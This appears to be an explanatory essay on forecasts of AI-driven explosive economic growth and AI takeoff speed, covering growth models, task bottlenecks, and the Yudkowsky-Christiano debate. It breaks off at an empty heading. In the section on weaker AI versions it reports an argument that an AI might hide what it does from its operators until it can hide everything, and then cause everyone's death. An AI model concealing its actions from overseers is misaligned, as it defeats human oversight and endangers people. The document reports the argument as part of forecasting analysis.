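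Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that growth would become explosive if AI automated only 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because chip research has had by far the best returns.

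A rough calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI does 20% of the work in chip research, and doubling AI labour multiplies total research effort by 2^0.2, a 15% increase. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research effort brings five doublings of computing power per dollar, so computing power per dollar doubles 0.2 × 5 times, or once. The new chips double AI labour again, so this loop reaches the threshold on its own. If AI does 13% of the work, the loop's strength is 0.13 × 5, or 0.65, and reaching the threshold also requires software research and reinvested income.

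In a simple simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calibration. They also note that an economy barely past the threshold could take many decades to reach very fast growth.

The low threshold assumes that AI can keep raising research effort by doing more and more of the same few tasks. In the calculation above, each doubling of AI labour adds 15% to research effort, however much AI labour there already is. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5 instead of 1, eliminating all the labour needed for 13% of research tasks would give a one-time gain of 15%, or 32% if the researchers who did those tasks moved to the remaining ones. The 13% threshold is therefore not a forecast of what happens when AI does 13% of the work. Davidson and colleagues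 find that growth can still be explosive despite bottlenecks from the remaining tasks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### The tasks that stay human

Economists disagree mostly about these bottlenecks. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended Baumol's cost disease to AI. The economy ends up limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Growth can then stay steady even when machines do almost everything. Likewise, a few slow steps in research could stop an explosion of ideas.

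Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for 60% of costs and makes them free, while people go on doing the other 40% exactly as before. Let a be the amount of automated work and h the amount of human work, both starting at 1. Output is

output = (0.6 × a^s + 0.4 × h^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, s is −1. When a rises to 10, output is 2.2 times its old level. As a grows without limit, its term shrinks to nothing, and output approaches 1/0.4, or 2.5 times its old level. That is 1.3 doublings. After that, even much better AI adds nothing unless it can do some of the remaining tasks.

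People whose jobs disappear wouldn't all stay idle, though. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, each of those tasks would get 2.5 times as much labour, and output would rise 6.25-fold, which is 2.6 doublings. The table gives the maximum gain for other assumptions.

| Share of tasks that stay human | σ | Freed workers don't move | Freed workers all move |
|---|---|---|---|
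| 40% | 0.5 | 2.5 times | 6.25 times |
| 25% | 0.33 | 2 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 0.33 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 0.7 | 215 times | 2,150 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu use this formula to argue that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks. They think people would insist on a human for at most 5% to 10% of today's tasks, and they consider a σ of 0.7 realistic, so output could grow more than a thousandfold. In their pessimistic case, with 25% of tasks and a σ of 1/3, output still grows eightfold.

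But the gain is eightfold only if every displaced worker moves, and twofold if none do. Estimates of σ also come from economies where machines gradually became more plentiful, never from one where most work became nearly free. Actual gains would be smaller than the maximum because AI labour won't be unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million AI workers.

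A one-time gain counts as explosive growth only if it comes quickly. For output to grow by 30% a year, a 2.5-fold rise would have to happen within three and a half years, and a 6.25-fold rise within seven. A 2.5-fold rise spread over 30 years would add about 3 percentage points to annual growth, which would roughly halve the world's current doubling time.

Growth stays high only if AI keeps taking over tasks. With σ at 0.5 and workers who move freely, growth of 30% a year requires AI to take over about 12% of the remaining human tasks every year. After 20 years, people would be doing 7% of the original tasks, and AI would have to automate 12% of those the next year. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI could automate the hardest tasks at that pace.

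Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect bottlenecks to ease slowly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) fits a model with a low σ to the history of automation in the United States. Growth speeds up in the model, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Because the pace of automation in the model is based on the past, the result is less informative about AI that learns jobs much faster than earlier machines could take them over.

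### Other reasons to expect less

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the smallest estimates. He starts with the finding that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the American economy, and assumes that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggest that AI would lower the total cost of such tasks by about 14%. Multiplying this saving by the share of tasks automated gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the whole decade. With some additional investment, output would rise by about 1%.

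If this applied to the whole world, annual growth would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, say from 3.3% to 3.4%, and the doubling time would fall by about seven months. The method is sound for small changes, but the result depends almost entirely on what AI could do when Acemoglu wrote. Even if firms automated every affected task with the same savings, productivity would rise by only about 3%. The effect would be large only if AI did many more kinds of work, cut costs much more, or sped up research, which the estimate leaves out.

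O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute most of the gap between low and high forecasts to different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. AI researchers usually assume that it will be able to do nearly any intellectual job, and most economists don't. The low forecasts cover only models about as capable as GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Many of the forecasts don't contradict each other, because they assume different levels of AI capability.

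The Foundation for American Innovation argues more broadly against explosive growth. It expects AI to speed up growth dramatically but temporarily, and doubts that growth could stay at 30% a year even with very capable AI. One of its arguments is that increasing returns in one firm or city may disappear in the economy as a whole. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits may get more productive as it grows, but people eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and a better way to make pizza doesn't necessarily help with hamburgers. This argument is a good reason to distrust estimates of r from single technologies, but it is a weaker objection to the model with no technological progress, which requires only constant returns.

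The think tank also argues that output needs buyers, and even rich people have only 24 hours a day in which to consume. If the owners of AI companies spent all their income on more AI, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. But investment counts as output too, and investors can keep buying factories for a long time if they expect people or governments to want the products later. Demand could still limit growth if most people lost their wages and had no other income to replace them.

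A third argument comes from the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, apart from rare breaks such as the spread of electricity. On his view, if productivity takes 70 years to double, the next doubling takes 140. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to cause another break, after which productivity would rise by larger amounts each year but its percentage growth would again decline. This pattern is evidence that new technologies rarely change growth permanently. However, none of those technologies replaced human labour in general, so the pattern doesn't rule out a different result from a technology that does.

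### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments could slow growth by limiting large training runs, restricting the data companies may use, or requiring a person to do certain jobs. A law that requires a person to supervise AI in courtrooms and hospitals has the same effect on growth as a technical bottleneck, because it raises the share of tasks that people must do. Unreliable AI also raises that share, because people have to make or check the decisions that companies can't trust an AI system to make on its own.

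Erdil and Besiroglu consider such limits unlikely to prevent explosive growth for several decades. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI promises far greater economic and military advantages. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. From the 1780s, Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to protect its lead in manufacturing, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers, and by the 1840s Britain had given up. Limits on computing power would also get harder to enforce as better software let people train capable systems with less computing power.

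The British case is only a partial parallel, since Britain's rivals wanted the technology it was trying to keep for itself. If every large country feared AI, no government would be trying to smuggle it in. The most advanced chips also come from far fewer factories than spinning machines did.

Davidson replies to general worries about bottlenecks that a single country willing to remove them would be enough. It would be enough eventually, but its effect on world growth would be small at first. Suppose a country with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. World growth would be only a little over 4% in the first year. The country would take nearly 13 years to reach half of world output, and even then the world would be growing by about 16% a year. The country would also have to find enough land, energy and imports to multiply its output almost thirtyfold.

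Slow adoption can prevent explosive growth even without legal restrictions. If full automation eventually raised world output 10,000-fold but took 80 years, output would grow by about 12% a year and double every six years. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation. Over that period, the same gain would mean growth of 26% to 36% a year, around the threshold for explosive growth. Their argument that adoption would be fast enough therefore depends on the total gain being enormous. With a hundredfold gain over 35 years, output would grow by 14% a year.

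### The forecasts compared

Few of these forecasts give a growth rate for a particular year. Most describe what would happen if AI reached a certain level.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Average of experts in an older survey, output per person to 2100 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Acemoglu's estimate, added to world growth of 3.3% | 3.4% | 21 years |
| Korinek and Suh, scenario with AI that can do all human work | about 18% | 4.2 years |
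| Threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Hanson, some jobs stay human | 36% | 27 months |
| Hanson, machines can do every job | 57% | 18 months |
| Davidson and colleagues, simulation | keeps rising | shrinks to zero within six years |

The third row comes from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Korinek is also one of Davidson's co-authors. In their scenario, growth could be several times as fast as today without counting as explosive.

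The survey was the most comprehensive Davidson could find in 2021. All the experts thought growth in output per person would very probably average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the organisers showed them only twentieth-century growth data and didn't ask about advanced AI, so the answers reflect what economists expect by default more than what they think such AI would do.

Davidson thinks there is a more than one in three chance that AI robots able to do any job would lead to explosive growth. He also sees a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, which puts the overall chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at about even if AI can do nearly all work this century, and consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

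Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth, though they judge each of nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. Both judgments can hold because small risks add up. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance of being right, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was right. Erdil and Besiroglu point out, however, that the objections are not independent. For instance, if intelligence turns out to be very useful for getting around obstacles, most of the bottlenecks become less serious together.

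### What the statistics show so far

World output shows no acceleration yet. The IMF's October 2026 outlook puts growth for the year at 3.1%, within the usual range. Hanson mentions that he had earlier extrapolated from historical data and got a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years. That has not happened, though he called the uncertainty large.

The economist William Nordhaus uses "Singularity" for the hypothesis that growth rises rapidly once information technology and AI cross some boundary. Davidson reports that Nordhaus looked for early signs of this and didn't find them. In 2021 Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about twenty years, but not as evidence about later dates.

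The statistics are a poor guide to future growth because automation has its largest effects when few tasks are left to automate. The table shows how much automation alone would add to output in a single year if AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year, σ is 0.5, and freed workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks people still do at the start of the year | Growth from automation that year | Doubling time at that rate |
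|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 34 years |
| 50% | 4% | 17 years |
| 20% | 11% | 7 years |
| 10% | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 5% | 56% | 1.6 years |

For the first fifty years, growth from automation stays at or below about 4% a year, even though the same process later leads to explosive growth. Ordinary growth already includes the effects of earlier kinds of automation, which makes any contribution from AI harder to see. Current figures suggest that AI isn't yet automating a further 1% of the world's work each year beyond what those earlier kinds automate. They can't show whether it will, or whether the last tasks will remain unautomated.

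Errors in measuring new products could hide some of AI's effect on growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt they could hide growth of 30% a year. They cite an estimate that counting free digital content would have added only 0.03 percentage points to annual American growth between 1995 and 2014. An effect of a few tenths of a point, closer to what one might expect from AI now, would be much easier to miss.

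A rise in growth would also be weak evidence, because the boom in AI investment could raise growth for several years and then end without a lasting change in productivity.

The share of income that goes to owners of capital may be a more useful sign than growth. In the models where machines replace labour easily, that share rises as the feedback loop gets stronger. If a few essential human tasks limit growth, those tasks become expensive, and workers can keep a large share of income even after machines do most of the work.

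## How abruptly the human pace could give way to the AI pace

If AI does speed up growth, the transition from the human pace of progress to the AI pace, called takeoff, could take decades, a few years or less than a day. People who agree about where it would end often disagree about how long it would take.

The best-known disagreement about how abrupt the change would be is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Paul Christiano. They debated it at length online (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky thinks AI is still below a threshold past which it would improve on a far shorter timescale than that of human research. Christiano thinks that people and machines working together passed k = 1 long before takeoff, and that one can forecast the speed of takeoff from how fast AI improves while people still do the research.

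### Is the threshold still ahead?

In a 2018 essay, Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't change so smoothly. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.999 more, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. An improvement that looks minor to the engineers could therefore move AI from self-improvement that dies out to self-improvement that keeps growing. Yudkowsky expected the mediocre system to come about a month before the great one, or possibly an hour.

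Christiano objects that k leaves out how long each round takes. He thinks even very weak systems can have a k above 1, so knowing that k has passed 1 is little help in predicting what happens next.

He also treats AI research as one job among many. If AI is about as good as people at most things, it should surpass them at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work. He guessed that AI would surpass people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. Even within research, people would still contribute for a while, so the pace would rise over years.

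Christiano's forecast starts from the point where AI contributes as much to AI research as people do. Suppose AI's contribution doubles every year and people's stays the same. If AI contributes an eighth as much as people this year, research goes 1.125 times as fast as it would without AI. Over the next five years it goes 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. The pace rises quickly once AI is ahead, but it doesn't jump in the year AI catches up. Christiano asks why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when a doubling time of about a year would already be short enough.

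After that, feedback would shorten each doubling. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, it might double it again in six months, and then again in three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year, so his "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's.

On Christiano's view, takeoff starts from the pace of AI research, where algorithmic efficiency already doubles about every eight months, rather than from an economy that doubles every twenty years. Reaching a doubling time of one month would therefore be an eightfold speed-up of AI research, compared with a 240-fold speed-up from the economy's pace.

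Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can measure this pace in a way that matters. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task takes, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of money. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

He also asked what would happen if one slow step stayed human, such as approval by journal editors. Christiano answered that he meant the speed-up of the whole field, including its bottlenecks. He conceded that takeoff would very likely be abrupt if people went a long time without using AI to speed up research, because they couldn't or wouldn't, and then suddenly started.

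Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shares Yudkowsky's expectation of abrupt change, but he said in reply to Christiano that his view doesn't rest on self-improvement. He added that he or Yudkowsky had probably sometimes confused the self-improvement threshold with others. He expects something more like the threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger write that AI may be able to do dramatic things before it does much to improve itself.

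### Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people (95% or more, by Yudkowsky's estimate), yet they have had far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Evolution can add only a few genes in the time since the two species split. A fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must therefore have produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear reactors, although its ancestors had only needed to chip stone tools and outwit each other.

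Yudkowsky takes this to show that some small changes in design can greatly increase generality, and that AI developers could come across one too. They could then exploit it much faster than evolution did. A company with a working artificial brain could make it a hundred times as large by using a hundred times as many chips.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano calls the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Natural selection favored individual animals that had surviving offspring, and a group's ability to do science was almost a by-product. Chimpanzees were therefore not selected for scientific ability, even if a small change would have improved it. AI companies try to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes earlier, while the systems are still weak. A system with roughly the abilities of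 a chimpanzee, but built to be useful, would therefore be very different from a chimpanzee.

Yudkowsky replies that this explains why AI might develop differently but doesn't show that its gains would come smoothly. He adds that the small change had a large effect regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

A participant in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, an online discussion of this point, agrees that such changes probably existed, but thinks the question is whether people would overlook similar changes to AI. If developers tried every simple and powerful change as soon as it became possible, few would be left to cause a jump later. But a field can neglect an approach for years because another is working well, so this part of Christiano's reply depends on how widely companies search for such changes.

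Davidson has roughly estimated how long AI developers would take to cross a gap like the one between chimpanzee and human brains. Human brains have about three times as many synapses. Under the usual rules for training, a model three times as large also needs about three times as much data, and therefore around ten times the computing power. The computing power used in training runs has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about a year and a half, which is very fast but not overnight. However, the calculation is based only on the difference in brain size, and Yudkowsky thinks design mattered too.

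In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticises Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, though he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He points out that even Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### Would weaker versions change the world first?

Christiano's positive case is that a worse version of something is easier to build, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal. If one company can raise the money to build an AI that could take over the world, another could have spent half as much on a slightly weaker one six months earlier and made absurd profits. Christiano thinks this reasoning has worked well for past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

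Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of a powerful AI will exist first but doubts that their effects will be nearly as large. For example, no currency launched a year before Bitcoin used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Fermi's pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but it produced hardly any power at that point.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why AI in particular might have little effect until late. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, and might act only once it could hide everything. Regulation would also hold back weaker systems, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps very little when approval takes months. He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual trend until AI is powerful enough to get around such barriers. In his main scenario, everyone then dies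 before a boom can show up in the statistics.

Both men use the game of Go as evidence. Within about two years, AI went from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than any human, which Yudkowsky sees as a sign of how abruptly abilities can rise even without self-improvement. Christiano attributes much of the jump to money. Few people had worked seriously on Go before the AI company DeepMind put a large team on it, and progress is easier on neglected problems. He expected AI research to attract trillions of dollars before the most dramatic changes, which would leave fewer easy gains.

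Events since 2021 support Christiano on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Christiano predicted, largely correctly, that coding assistants, which he then considered almost useless, would steadily improve and make programming much faster well before anything more extreme happened. Yudkowsky has since conceded that AI took longer than he expected to get from the apparent level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. But world output has stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky predicted.

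A more demanding prediction of Christiano's may soon be testable. In 2022 he wrote that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and more likely about $1 trillion. On METR's figures, AI may already have sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. However, that figure may not apply to the whole field, and the value people get from AI is much harder to measure than what they pay for it.

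### Four years before one year

To make the disagreement more precise, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

Output doubles in four years if it grows 19% a year, and in one year if it grows 100%. If annual growth rose from 3% to 10%, then 20%, 30%, 40% and finally 100%, output would grow 2.4-fold in the four years before the final year, and takeoff would be slow. If growth went straight from 3% to 100%, output would have risen by only 13% in the preceding four years, and takeoff would be fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that even Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

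The test works for any length of time, so one can also apply it to the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) took estimates of world output, mostly DeLong's, and looked for any doubling that came without an earlier one taking at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled within 4,000 years.
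- Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

The older case coincides with the beginning of farming. AI Impacts estimates that a doubling at the previous rate would have taken around 45,000 years, but this case is less certain because there are very few data points. Both cases depend on the ancient figures that Garfinkel considers too poor to show how growth changed.

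The industrial revolution was not a fast takeoff by this test. Since the year 1, the largest drop in doubling time from one doubling to the next was from 600 years to 200, only a factor of three. A fast takeoff would therefore be more sudden, relative to the growth before it, than anything in the period with reasonably good data. Because the test measures only relative suddenness, the prehistoric takeoffs it counts as fast lasted thousands of years.

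### Gradual AI progress could still fail the test

AI could improve steadily and still produce a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. While the AI part is small, even rapid growth in it barely changes the total. By the time its effect is large, AI may be close to taking over.

A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out how fast growth would have to be, assuming that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first year in which total output doubles is the one in which AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI grows from almost nothing to half of the economy, which nearly doubles total output, and growth in human output is enough to complete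 the doubling.

The table extends the calculation to other growth rates and assumes that human output grows by 3% a year.

| AI output multiplies each year by | Total growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.1 times | slow |
| 3 | 2.2 times | slow |
| 4 | 1.7 times | fast |
| 10 | 1.3 times | fast |

The dividing line is a little above threefold growth a year, and AI may already be growing faster than that. The stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly threefold, so the amount of AI work of a fixed quality might be growing about tenfold a year. If AI could do every job, the bottom row would apply, and output would rise by only about a quarter in the four years before the year in which it doubled.

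But AI can't yet do every job. As long as people have to do some essential tasks, AI output adds less to the economy than the simple sum implies, and growth would rise more gradually. So the bottlenecks that make explosive growth less likely also make a slow takeoff more likely if explosive growth does happen.

Some critics reject output as a measure of takeoff. AI could become impossible to control before growth speeds up, or a new technology could lower measured output at first, while companies reorganise their work around it. A fast takeoff by this measure would also be weak evidence for Yudkowsky's threshold, since slow adoption followed by rapid automation could produce the same numbers.

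People have drawn different conclusions from AI progress in 2025 and 2026. Some think takeoff hasn't begun, because AI has had no clear effect on world output. Others think a slow takeoff is under way, because AI already makes programmers and mathematicians more productive. Still others think recent progress makes a fast takeoff, as Christiano defines it, more likely, because the sooner AI can double world output in one year, the less time weaker systems have to spread and double it in four years.

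The arithmetic supports this last argument if powerful AI is close. If output first doubled within a year in 2031, a slow takeoff would require average growth of 19% a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, but the IMF expects 3.4% growth for 2027. However, someone who expects a long delay between powerful AI and its effect on the economy can still expect a slow takeoff.

### Why a fixed generation time rules out infinite growth

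Most models of the software loop treat improvement as continuous, so if the loop accelerates, capability reaches infinity at some date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord shows that this can't happen if improvements come in separate rounds with a minimum length. If each round takes at least a month, for example, the loop can complete at most twelve rounds a year. By any given date it has made a finite number of improvements, each of finite size, so capability is still finite, however large the improvements get.

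Capability can grow very fast and still be finite at every date. For example, suppose it starts at 2 and each monthly round squares it. After five rounds it is above four billion, and its doubling time has fallen from a month to about two days.

A doubling time can't show whether a loop will reach infinity, because it combines the length of a round with the size of the improvement. The table compares the squaring loop with one that only doubles capability each round, but in which each round takes half as long as the one before. A month counts as four weeks.

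| Round | Doubling time in both loops | Loop with shorter and shorter rounds | Squaring loop with one-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 weeks | 4, after 1 month | 4, after 1 month |
| 2 | 2 weeks | 8, after 1.5 months | 16, after 2 months |
| 3 | 1 week | 16, after 1.75 months | 256, after 3 months |
| 4 | half a week | 32, after 1.88 months | 65,536, after 4 months |

In any given round, both loops have the same doubling time. The squaring loop gains far more per round, but only the other loop reaches infinity. It does so at the end of the second month, because infinitely many of its rounds fit into two months.

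Ord proves that infinite growth requires only that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and that capability have no upper limit. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If they take one month, then half a month, then a third of a month, and so on, the hundredth takes only about seven hours, but the total time has no limit. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 months, infinitely many rounds fit into a little over eight years. The improvements can also shrink, as long as their total has no limit.

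Continuous models don't always lead to infinite growth either. In the idea equation with a fixed number of chips, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and any exponent above zero eventually gives infinite growth. Ord considers a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of A instead, which could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one benefits a little from the others' work. Growth still accelerates, but going from a thousand researchers to a million only doubles the growth rate. In the idea equation with λ at 1 and β at 0.8, the same increase would multiply the growth rate by four.

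Forecasts of the software loop can fit infinitely many doublings into a few months or years only because they let the generation time shrink without limit. Ord thinks AI could shorten it a lot but is very unlikely to bring it close to zero. His result doesn't settle whether takeoff would be abrupt, since growth can be far too fast for people to follow without approaching infinity in a finite time. But it makes the shortest achievable generation time one of the most important unknowns.

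### Four phases of takeoff

Ord divides the mixed path he finds plausible into four phases: exponential growth at the human pace, acceleration as the rounds get shorter, exponential growth at the machine pace, and a plateau.

Suppose, for example, that each round doubles capability. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first four rounds then take 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months.

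| Year | Doublings during the year | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3 times |
| 3 | 3.9 | 15 times |
| 4 | 11.8 | about 3,500 times |
| 5 | 12 | about 4,100 times |

The acceleration lasts seven rounds, or just over three years. Without the floor, capability would reach infinity after 40 months. With it, capability has doubled ten times by then, to about a thousand times its starting level. The floor makes hardly any difference for the first three years, so an observer in the third year couldn't tell from the growth figures whether a floor existed.

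The length of the acceleration depends mostly on how quickly the rounds get shorter. The loop takes about nine years to reach the floor if each round takes 10% less time than the last, and less than two years if each takes half as long. The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano can be restated in these terms. Christiano expects the generation time to fall over several years as AI takes over more of the research, while Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can redesign itself could cut it almost at once.

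The AI pace in this example is twelve times the human pace, and would be even if each round improved capability by only 10%. The doubling time would then fall from a little over seven years to a little over seven months. The gain per round affects both speeds, but as long as it stays constant, the speed-up comes entirely from the shorter rounds.

The machine-speed phase might be short. If the upper limit were a million times the starting level, a loop that kept its full speed would come close to that limit about 13 months after reaching the floor. In practice, growth would start to slow before then.

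### Estimates of how long takeoff would last

The best-known numerical estimate is Davidson's, from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do all of them. This measures what AI can do, so slow adoption doesn't affect it the way it affects Christiano's test. Davidson also gave odds for AI research alone. All his figures assume that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100.

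| Takeoff takes less than | All cognitive tasks | AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson expected a shorter takeoff for the whole economy because he thought AI would automate its own research early. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already be able to do more than 20% of AI research, so it would be improving faster. He called his 10% probability of a takeoff of under three months especially uncertain.

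The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* summarises Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them, then less than another year to become significantly superhuman. It compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Christiano's supporters sometimes call such a takeoff slow because it is continuous, though three years would be a very short time for AI to learn most of the world's office work.

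These odds are now mainly of historical interest because they predate AI agents that can do much research, and most of the data on how much AI speeds research up. Newer work mostly estimates other things. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation, for example, estimates how many years of AI progress the software loop could fit into one year. It doesn't update the 2023 figures, because it starts when AI can already do all the research and leaves out the time taken to get there. Other forecasters now prefer to measure the time between the first transformatively useful AI and AI that is better than people at nearly everything.

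Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. If that counts as passing Davidson's 20% mark, his 2023 odds for AI research imply only a 30% chance of full automation by about the summer of 2029. Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures reaches nearly full automation by the end of 2027, about 16 months after the mark, which would have counted as a surprisingly short takeoff in 2023. But people still supervised the work that Claude led, and Davidson's definition requires AI that could readily do the tasks itself, so AI research may not have passed the mark yet.

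## What shorter doubling times would mean for institutions, and how long they could last

If world output doubles every twenty years, it doubles five times in a century and ends up 32 times as large. If it doubled every two years, the same growth would take a decade. Suppose a law to control some kind of factory waste takes five years to pass, and the waste grows in line with output. By the time the law passes, there is 19% more waste at the slower pace and 5.7 times as much at the faster one.

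| What takes time | Length | Output growth meanwhile, doubling every 20 years | Output growth meanwhile, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US presidential term | 4 years | 15% | 4 times |
| A slow law | 5 years | 19% | 5.7 times |
| Training a doctor | about 10 years | 41% | 32 times |
| Opening a mine | about 16 years | 74% | 256 times |
| A working life | 40 years | 4 times | about a million times |

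Lawmakers already face a pace like this in AI itself. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, it doubles about five times in that time. ChatGPT came out halfway through, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models that the first draft hadn't covered.

### A century of progress in ten years

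In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that total factor productivity has recently grown 1.25% a year. Fitting a century of that growth into a decade would require productivity to double about every five and a half years. Their claim about technology is weaker than a claim that output will double five times in a decade.

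MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea equation, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. For technology to grow ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to jump 21.5-fold (10^(1/0.75)). It then has to grow by 40% a year, ten times as fast as now, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Together, the jump and ten years of this growth increase research effort about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, research effort has to double roughly every year.

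Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the research effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year models became ten times cheaper to run and companies had 2.5 times as many chips to run them on. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no software loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in total. The equation then gives a 50-fold rise in productivity, or more than 300 years of progress.

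The calculation behind this apparently enormous margin assumes that thinking can replace experiments. To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the required increase in research effort about tenfold, to 10,000-fold. They add that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, and that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. But a tenfold allowance is enough only if experiments slow research by a fixed factor. In Whitfill and Wu's formula with σ at 0.5, additional thinking alone can at most double research effort.

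A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, based on a point by Phil Trammell, covers research in which some experiments must happen one after another. Growth then depends on the logarithm of research effort, so every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Leaving aside that ideas get harder to find, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology grow 13 times as fast, compared with about 180,000 times as fast in the original equation. Growth is 13 times today's rate only at the end of the decade. The average is about seven times today's rate, which would bring seventy years of progress in ten. Accounting for ideas getting harder to find would lower this further. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is then no longer clear.

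### Why deliberation would lag behind

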